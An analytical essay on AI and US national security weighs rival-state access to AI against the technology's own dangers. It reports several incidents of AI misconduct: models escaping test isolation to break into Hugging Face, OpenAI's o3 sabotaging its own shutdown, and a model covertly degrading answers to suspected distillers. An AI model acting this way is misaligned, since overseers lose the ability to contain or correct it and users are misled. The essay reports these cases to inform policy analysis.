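# Weighing Two AI Threats to National Security: A Rival's Access to Advanced AI and the Dangers of the Technology Itself

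## The two dangers and the policies that act on them

Governments that treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security face two dangers. A rival state may obtain the technology and use it to gain military, economic or intelligence advantages. The technology may also do harm whoever owns it, because criminals and terrorists can misuse it, it can fail, and its operators can lose control of it. A policy that reduces one danger may also reduce the other, have no effect on it or make it worse, and most policies that restrict AI slow domestic progress or weaken allies' trust. The main case is the United States' rivalry with China.

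Anthropic, an American AI developer, faced a choice of this kind in February 2026, when it first had its Mythos models. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human security researchers. Anthropic could sell access to everyone, limit access to chosen users, or keep Mythos to itself.

Selling the model openly would have raised both dangers. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi took Anthropic's word for the model's abilities and expected attackers to gain ways into nearly all software, including every major operating system and browser. A Chinese intelligence service could have bought the same access through a front company. But software makers everywhere could also have searched their own products for flaws, and the sales would have helped pay for the next model. Keeping the model in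 house would have shut out criminals and rivals only until another developer, perhaps a Chinese one, reached the same ability, because the flaws would still have been in the software.

Anthropic gave only selected users access to the model. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reported that the model flagged over 10,000 serious flaws across roughly 50 partners, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in its Firefox browser. Safety was probably not the only motive for limiting access. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) noted that Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to serve a wider public.

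General release came in June, with stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the wait probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was listing commercial sacrifices, so he seems to have meant Anthropic's lead over its competitors. If other American companies did not slow down, the country may have lost little. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the defenders' head start lasted about six months at most, counting from the launch of Glasswing in April.

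### How developers build models and how others copy them

A model such as Mythos is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the weights until the network predicts a large body of text well. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one today.

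*Compute* means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. It matters at both stages, since a country with few chips may train a good model but be unable to run many copies of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, as a physical input that states can count, track and withhold.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Many developers keep the file on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Distillation* copies part of a stronger model's ability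 without access to its file. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same ability independently.

### Rival acquisition

Rival acquisition means that a competing state obtains advanced AI by building, buying, renting, copying or stealing it. To build its own models, a state needs chips, which its companies can manufacture, import or buy from smugglers. They can also rent compute in a data centre abroad. No chip then crosses the rival's border, so a rule about shipping goods may not apply. Amodei therefore wants limits on China's remote access to data centres as well as on chip exports, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

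Copying is harder to police. A company distilling a model may look like any other heavy customer, and attempts to stop it can affect honest users. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* recounts that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that its Fable 5 model had silently limited its answers to users the company suspected of trying to replicate its technology. Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. Downloading open weights is legal and free, but the United States and China can each use the other's open models. Within about three weeks in April 2026, R&D World noted, Google released Gemma 4, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek released open models of their own.

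Each route gives a rival something different. Chips let it train successive generations of models. Stolen weights give it a single model, which becomes outdated as the frontier advances, and a subscription only lets it use a model, with access that the seller can end. Closing one route may also lead the rival to use another. If laboratories that are denied chips turn to distillation, a count of blocked chips overstates what the policy achieves.

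The harm depends on what the rival can do with the technology and when it gets it. The *lead* is the number of months by which the best American models precede equally capable Chinese ones. The most serious fear is that one state will gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate its rivals militarily or politically. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any state could attain such a monopoly. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that a nuclear-armed state has too many ways to hide, disperse and randomise its forces for an attacker to be sure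 of destroying them, and that no attacker could rehearse the strike under real conditions.

### The technology's own dangers

Misuse by people outside government is the most familiar of these dangers. A capable model may help a small group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, which once took the resources of a state. Fearon considers this spread of destructive means a more serious threat than great-power war. Accidents can also happen, when a developer rushes out a flawed system or an army relies on one that fails under untested conditions. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, blames competition, because companies and countries that fear falling behind cut corners on safety and security.

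Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. An incident in July 2026 fell short of that but pointed towards it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei granted that the damage was small but worried about a group of equally disobedient and more capable systems.

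AI can also make a crisis between states more likely. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, observes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to acquire the means for a disarming first strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities already feared the United States would use Mythos against them.

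The two dangers overlap. A rival that obtains frontier AI becomes another developer that can lose control of it, and as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, one state's loss of control endangers all the others. An analyst who lists that harm under both dangers counts it twice.

### What each policy does to each danger

The table gives the likely direction of each policy's effect. Several entries hold only under conditions, which the text below it explains.

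| Policy | Rival acquisition | The technology's own dangers | Main side cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Lowers | Lowers | Slower research |
| Chip export controls | Lowers, if they hold | Lowers misuse; may sharpen crises | Lost sales, friction with allies |
| Limits on access to models | Lowers | Lowers misuse; also slows defenders | Lost users at home and abroad |
| Testing before release | Little effect | Lowers | Delay |
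| Agreements with the rival | Depends on verification | Lowers | Exposure of secrets |
| Pacing | Raises, unless the rival slows too | Lowers | Delayed benefits and revenue |
| Subsidies and deregulation | Lowers, by lengthening the lead | Mostly raises | Public money |

Protecting model weights comes closest to serving both aims without conflict, because the same security measures keep out both foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs. It can still slow development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of October 2026 disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model while the company strengthened its defences against theft.

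An *export control* is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on giving foreign nationals access to it. Export controls on chips are the main instrument of *denial*, meaning policy intended to keep chips, models or know-how from a rival. Some of the same measures also work against terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track shipments and have chips report their location so that terrorists can't get them. But the controls could contribute to a crisis, because a state that loses access to chips may conclude that its rival is trying for dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to such attempts with sabotage.

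Limits on access to models hinder both attackers and distillers, but they also exclude defenders who are not on the approved list. Homeland Security Newswire argues that adversaries will get the capability anyway, through illicit access or *jailbreaking* (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), while those who repair software lose time. OpenAI made a similar complaint in June 2026, when it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that the company was concerned for security professionals and international partners. OpenAI had sales at stake, but the argument does not depend on its word. Whether the limits do more good than harm depends on how much of the important software is maintained by people on the list.

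Testing a model before release keeps it from a rival only if the results lead someone to withhold it. An American order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Participation is voluntary, and the administration completed the framework for testing hacking ability in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Thirty days is a modest part of a lead of several months over a rival. The order's larger weakness is its coverage, because the cheap open-weight models fell below its capability threshold, at least when R&D World examined it in June.

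Agreements depend on what each side can check. A hotline for reporting AI incidents requires little trust, but a limit on military AI requires a great deal because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that checking such a limit would require inspectors to see deep into both sides' economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on marks or hardware that make military systems recognisable.

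*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without halting development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports two ways of doing this that Amodei described: capping the compute that goes into AI research, or blocking the training and release of new models until their safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards developers for making safer systems. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. This would slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. These measures give safety researchers time, but they also give Chinese developers time to catch up unless something else slows them. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls, and in *We Must Pace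 the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full stop because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Subsidies and deregulation usually lengthen the American lead by helping developers move faster, but this adds to the haste that Brundage warns about. They also produce better models for a rival to steal or distil. But public money for chip factories makes the supply less dependent on Taiwan and has little direct effect on how carefully anyone trains a model, whereas dropping a testing requirement affects that directly. Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is dangerous in itself. She thinks the main risk of miscalculation lies in the long uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Her argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and competitors have reasons to keep secrets.

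### What a comparison of costs and benefits has to contain

Directions are not enough to choose by. A comparison needs the probability and the size of each harm, the amount by which the policy changes each of them, the side costs, the timing, and some judgement of whether the government could reverse the step. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, and the core of the calculation is then:

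net benefit = fall in expected harm from rival acquisition + fall in expected harm from the technology's own dangers − side costs

A policy can also increase the expected harm from either danger. Policies should be judged by their marginal effect, meaning how much they change expected harm, and the total size of a threat is a poor guide to that change. In an invented example, rival acquisition has a 30% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and the technology's own dangers have a 10% chance of causing the same amount. The expected harms are 300 and 100 units, so rival acquisition is three times as large a threat. A tighter chip rule costs 5 units and lowers the 30% only to 29%, because earlier rules have already achieved most of the possible reduction. It reduces expected harm by 10 units, for a net benefit of 5. A testing requirement also costs 5 units but lowers the 10% to 7%. It reduces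 expected harm by 30 units, for a net benefit of 25, so the government should adopt it first.

Including the cross-effect can change the result. If testing delays American models enough to raise the chance of harm from the rival from 30% to 32%, testing loses 20 of those units and is worth no more than the chip rule. If the chance rises to 32.5%, testing is worth nothing. Nobody can measure these probabilities with confidence, and estimates differ widely, but a calculation like this at least shows what people would have to disagree about to prefer different policies.

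It also assumes that policy can change the level of risk. Amodei makes the same point when he objects to describing AI development as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. This view suits his company, which justifies its existence by saying it builds AI more safely than others would, but anyone who recommends a safety policy seems to need the same assumption.

Timing affects both the harms and the policies meant to reduce them. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help those who repair software more than those who attack it. If so, restricting access to a model helps most when the users who get access patch software quickly, and the benefit shrinks as rivals approach the same ability. Chip controls tend to work more slowly, because a rival keeps using the chips it already has.

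The less certain the estimates are, the more it matters whether a policy can be reversed. A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after a government order, and restored one to the public within weeks. But a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published, and a government cannot easily recover exported chips. A government can repeal an export control, but any chip industry the rival built in response will remain. A developer that holds back training can resume it whenever it likes, but it may not regain the months of lead it gave up.

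## Putting the rival first, by denial or by market share

Some American officials think a rival's access to advanced AI is clearly the greater threat. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported a speech of September 2026 in which the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", including the large American defence budget. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) had reported the same ranking in June. In the calculation above, Bessent treats the harm from rival acquisition as so large that even a small rise in its probability outweighs any likely gain in safety. Bloomberg thought the September remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so some of this is probably salesmanship, though there is a serious argument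 behind it.

### From AI to power, and from power to coercion

The argument for putting the rival first is that AI provides military, intelligence and economic power, that an early lead may grow, and that an authoritarian state with a large lead would use it to coerce others. On this view, delay at home is itself a security risk, even if it improves safety.

The clearest evidence that AI gives states power comes from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign autonomously. The group tried about thirty organisations and got into only roughly four. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) cites the case. The essay is by Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute,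 and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that American intelligence agencies described AI in their March 2026 threat assessment as already influencing targeting in recent conflicts. The economic claim comes from the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote and dispute the plan's prediction that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

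A lead in AI would matter far more if it grew by itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American policymakers came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three were true, a small lead at the right moment could permanently decide the rivalry.

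In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

The Commission's evidence seems thin. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission said in its report that the two countries were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies in general, with each ahead in some of them. That doesn't show that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare" on the day the report appeared.

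The claim about coercion depends on China's intentions. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Chinese and American aims for the world order are incompatible, and point to China's planning for an invasion of Taiwan. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Outsiders can only infer China's intentions, but a fair chance of coercion is enough to support the argument if the harm would be very large.

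Chinese commentators reason similarly about the United States. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, collects the views of Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. If both governments accept this reasoning, each will speed up its AI development because the other does.

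The last step, from coercion to the danger of delay, dominated Washington in mid-September 2026, after Amodei had called for pacing. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* quoted President Trump's reply the next day, "whoever wins AI wins", and reported his view that winning would itself help with the technology's risks. Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Arbel and Tokson quote an earlier, blunter statement by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned systems don't reliably do what people intend.

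These officials don't all reject safety measures. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" and told reporters that companies could slow down if they wanted to. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, told Amodei something similar. This creates a problem for their argument, because if a six-month moratorium would give China the edge, so would a voluntary six-month delay by all the leading American companies. Johnson and Sacks might reply that companies can judge better than Congress when a delay is worth it, or that they can resume faster. Those are reasonable objections to a mandatory pause, but they have little to do with China.

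### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think even an agreement binding both countries to delay would make things worse. In their view, China wants an agreement partly because it is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone slows down. They also expect China to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it.

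Dodge and Hochberg expect bad faith, and they also think that nobody could verify the limits. Arms control usually caps the number of objects, such as missiles. But one model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would find the same inventory whatever the model was used for. Vaynman and Volpe saw a similar difficulty and proposed marking military systems, while Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should not pursue limits.

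They support this with history. Other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union, they say, had an extremely poor record of keeping arms agreements. President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They leave out cases that went better. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other country eliminate a whole class of missiles, although the United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty.

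Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and expertise, rather than seek an agreement. They cite estimates that the West's control over these bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years.

Their verification argument raises a problem for their own proposal, however. They admit that enforcement of the chip rules is weak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over a scheme to hide the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could probably use some of the same tracking to check a joint limit on compute. If they can't track chips that well, denial will fail too. Denial does have the advantage of needing cooperation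 only from allies and American companies, not from the rival.

The essay is also less valuable as expert testimony for two reasons, though neither affects its logic. According to a disclosure in the essay, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part that contains the verification argument and the detailed case for denial, using ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors. Anthropic also supports chip controls.

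The same part describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to control who gets the technology. It seems at least as good a reason to be careful about building it, yet they conclude that going "as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to stay ahead.

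### Selling to the world instead

Dodge and Hochberg complain that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice. The plan's strategy for beating China was mainly to sell AI abroad. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the plan's aim of exporting the "full AI technology stack", which includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI: "Winning the AI race = market share."

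The reasoning is that a country that builds its data centres, software and training around American products will find it expensive to switch. The United States then earns money from the country, shapes its standards and can threaten to withhold supplies. If Washington refuses to sell, China gets these advantages instead. Sacks warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models to poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, drew a lesson from telecommunications, where countries had bought Huawei equipment because the United States hadn't put together a competing package.

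An earlier study, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), helps to place these views. Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and sorted their views into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. The study is mainly about countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which buy from both the United States and China, so its categories don't settle what the United States should sell to China.

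Control would keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. If he is right, a data centre in the Gulf would be a liability, because the host government could steal the model weights or seize the building. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Some supporters also worry about the technology's own dangers, and fear that each new country at the frontier would leave less room for careful testing.

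Diffusion means spreading American technology as fast as possible. Chipmakers, Meta and venture capital firms favour versions of it, and all of them have money at stake. Their argument has some historical support, though. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow, and Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly shrank the market for British firms. Supporters also think the opportunity will be brief because Chinese chip production is growing.

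Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would attach conditions to its sales. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI suggest requiring buyers to protect model weights and report AI incidents. Others would ask for wider concessions, such as dropping Huawei or ending joint military exercises with China. Washington has to judge its bargaining power correctly, and deals take time. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China had cited delays in licensing a Microsoft project in the UAE as proof that the United States was unreliable.

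The choice between control and diffusion depends heavily on how fast AI will change the world. Winter-Levy found that people who expect sudden breakthroughs tend to favour control, because delaying a rival even briefly may then matter a great deal. Supporters of diffusion often compare AI to electricity. They cite the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that general-purpose technologies have affected the balance of power slowly and indirectly, by raising productivity. On that view, the country that uses AI most widely gains more than the country that invents it first.

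Bessent's view is therefore hard to reconcile with Krishnan's. If a Chinese win would mean "no day after tomorrow", as Bessent put it, then advanced chips are far too dangerous to spread for the sake of market share. But if market share decides the outcome, the contest will take many years, and delaying a few months for testing can't be a catastrophe. A government could sell older chips and withhold the best ones, which is roughly how the administration could defend allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The administration would still have to explain why a short delay is intolerable in a long commercial contest.

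AI Frontiers questions whether selling chips creates the right kind of dependence. Huawei's 5G equipment requires Huawei's software, but a buyer of Nvidia chips can run any model on them. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models they had created. Chip exports can therefore help Nvidia while strengthening the Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Google. They also force American developers, who are short of chips themselves, to compete with foreign buyers. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the government's order on AI exports, acknowledged that Washington might subsidise foreign data centres that then run Chinese models.

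The danger of losing the hardware market was also smaller than Sacks implied, at least in December 2025. Huawei was making an estimated 805,000 AI chips a year, too few for Chinese demand, and was not exporting any. It did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027. AI Frontiers favours renting out chips in American data centres over selling them, because renting brings in continuing revenue and lets the provider vet customers and cut them off.

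The objection is stronger for models than for chips. AI Frontiers itself notes that Nvidia's mature software makes training on Chinese chips slower and more expensive, so customers do depend on Nvidia to some extent. It is less clear that the United States can use that dependence. The Cipher Brief found that Beijing was steering its large technology companies away from the H200 even after Washington had approved sales, so Beijing seems to have recognised the risk of dependence. Dependence probably gives Washington more influence over countries in the middle than over China.

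### Whether a lead of months becomes power

Denial and market share both depend on the assumption that being ahead brings power, which is the weakest step in the argument. The gap between American and Chinese models is usually a matter of months. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead nearly meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. They need clean data, secure equipment, clear lines of authority and a way to connect new software to old systems. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon work only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war.

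Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality. A three-month lead can disappear if the other side puts its models to use faster. This weakens the case against a short delay at the frontier, but China remains a concern because it can direct its technology companies to help its armed forces. Someone who puts the rival first could accept Estes's point and spend more on military adoption. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* takes this view. It counts five races, including the use of AI in security agencies and in the economy, and rates the United States as weaker in most of them than in the race for AGI.

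The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that anyone can win the AI race. In an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he said that the race has no finish line. He compared frontier models to ever faster cars, saying that most drivers gain nothing from a car that can do 500 miles an hour instead of 100. He made exceptions for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, where the very best model does matter. Both matter to a government concerned with security.

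Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that the leader's advances also help its competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also documented what it considers distillation by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

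Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depended on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that outsiders found hard to copy. AI also depends on hardware, so if ideas leak but chips don't, that is a reason to guard the chips. Arbel and Tokson suggest that a durable lead may come from chip design, advanced chipmaking, data centres and power generation. Their title overstates their argument, since they accept that an American lead is worth having and object mainly to treating it as a reason to skip the normal weighing of costs and benefits.

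Arbel and Tokson are most persuasive on decisive advantage. A lead of months would bring lasting dominance only if the leader used it to do something the rival couldn't undo after catching up. They can think of only a few such acts: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening it with annihilation. All of them risk nuclear war, and many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. This supports Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike.

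A writer for the Lowy Institute argues that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States will probably not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb. The nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) adds that victories in the nuclear and space races didn't last long or mean much.

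Cyber operations are the best reply to these critics. An army needs years to absorb a new model, but an intelligence service can start using one against a foreign network almost at once. A few months' head start is enough to find flaws that nobody has repaired, copy secrets and leave hidden ways back in. Fixing the original flaws later doesn't recover the stolen data. Mythos gave the American side a head start of about six months, and a Chinese lead of the same length would be a serious threat, though well short of domination. But the Chinese group behind the 2025 spying campaign used an American model, which shows that a rival may not need to be ahead, and limiting access addresses that danger more directly than developing AI faster does.

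Recursive self-improvement could turn the same lead in months into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every twelve months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI-assisted research shortens the doubling time to three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader 4 times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

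Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate like this. Each improvement in AI tends to require a multiple of the previous computing power, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit it. China may be better placed than the United States on some of these. They also point out that a competitor will start to catch up once its own systems begin improving themselves. That is probably true if progress eventually slows, but the case for racing only requires the gap to stay wide long enough for the leader to do something irreversible. Nobody knows whether it would, and even with a superior model, the leader would still need factories and soldiers for many uses of force.

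A decisive advantage also requires the leader to control its own system. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. A state that controlled such a swarm might gain a great deal from being a few months ahead. If it couldn't, being first would only mean that the accident happened there. Faster progress in AI makes a lead of months more valuable, but it also gives the leader less time to find out whether it can control its systems.

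## Putting the technology's own dangers first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the tension between speed and control to argue against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper was published a month after the US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for has already accepted premises that make the race a terrible idea. They don't claim that superintelligence is coming, or that it would probably escape control.

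### How the case for racing turns on itself

The case for racing needs two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, or see where it was heading and interfere. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody can dominate a country that can still destroy their cities. The second premise is that governments understand all this, since a government that had never thought about superintelligence would have no reason to race for it, and that they put their own survival first.

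But Beijing can reason from the same premises and conclude that an American project threatens its existence, so it has to act before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think it might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that Washington would rather fight a limited war than start a full nuclear exchange. American advocates of a lead have given Beijing grounds for alarm. Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In one war game about an AI race, the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though players in a game don't face the real consequences of attacking.

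The United States could race to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack in three cases, but each has a problem. First, China might fail to see what superintelligence meant, but then China would not be racing, and the usual reason for an American race would disappear. Second, the United States might keep the project secret, but the project would need enormous data centres and power supplies, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but that requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Better security against spies doesn't help either, because a China that can't steal the research has more reason to attack.

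The second danger is loss of control, which the premises make both more harmful and more likely. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to outclass every other AI system, which suggests very fast progress, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would also push them to move people and compute from safety research to capabilities. This part of the argument holds up well because it doesn't depend on how Beijing reacts. However, it doesn't establish how large the risk is. If control turns out to be easy, the risk could be much higher than it would otherwise have been and still be small.

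The third danger is that, even if the system obeys, whoever controls it could use it to seize power at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security services would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A coup would become much easier, and a secret, hurried project would give Congress and the public little chance to prevent one. The race might therefore end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. That should worry Americans, but it may not worry the few people who decide whether to race, since they may expect to hold the power themselves. The leaders of a one-party state might even see more power at the centre as a reason to race.

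### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Someone could accept all three dangers and still think the race inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead. The two situations rank the outcomes for each state differently, from best to worst:

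- **Prisoner's dilemma:** racing alone > both holding back > both racing > holding back alone
- **Trust dilemma:** both holding back > racing alone > both racing > holding back alone

Only the top two outcomes change places, but this changes what a sensible government does. In a trust dilemma, a state will do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or racing. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the ranking with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, which justify holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. They chose the numbers only to show the structure, so real governments might need far more trust.

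Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a government could still end up racing. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, so it builds. If an agreement lowered the 20% to 5%, Washington would hold back. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require governments to be that selfless, but it does require them to take the danger of their own projects seriously. A government that puts the risk at 1% and values dominance will most want to be the only one racing, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

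The most common objection is that China may not reciprocate American restraint. Under Katzke and Futerman's proposal, the United States would hold back only while it had reason to think China was doing the same, and a China that put its survival first would have the same incentive. This answers the claim that every rival must cheat, but it fails if China's leaders want dominance more than safety, as Dodge and Hochberg believe they do.

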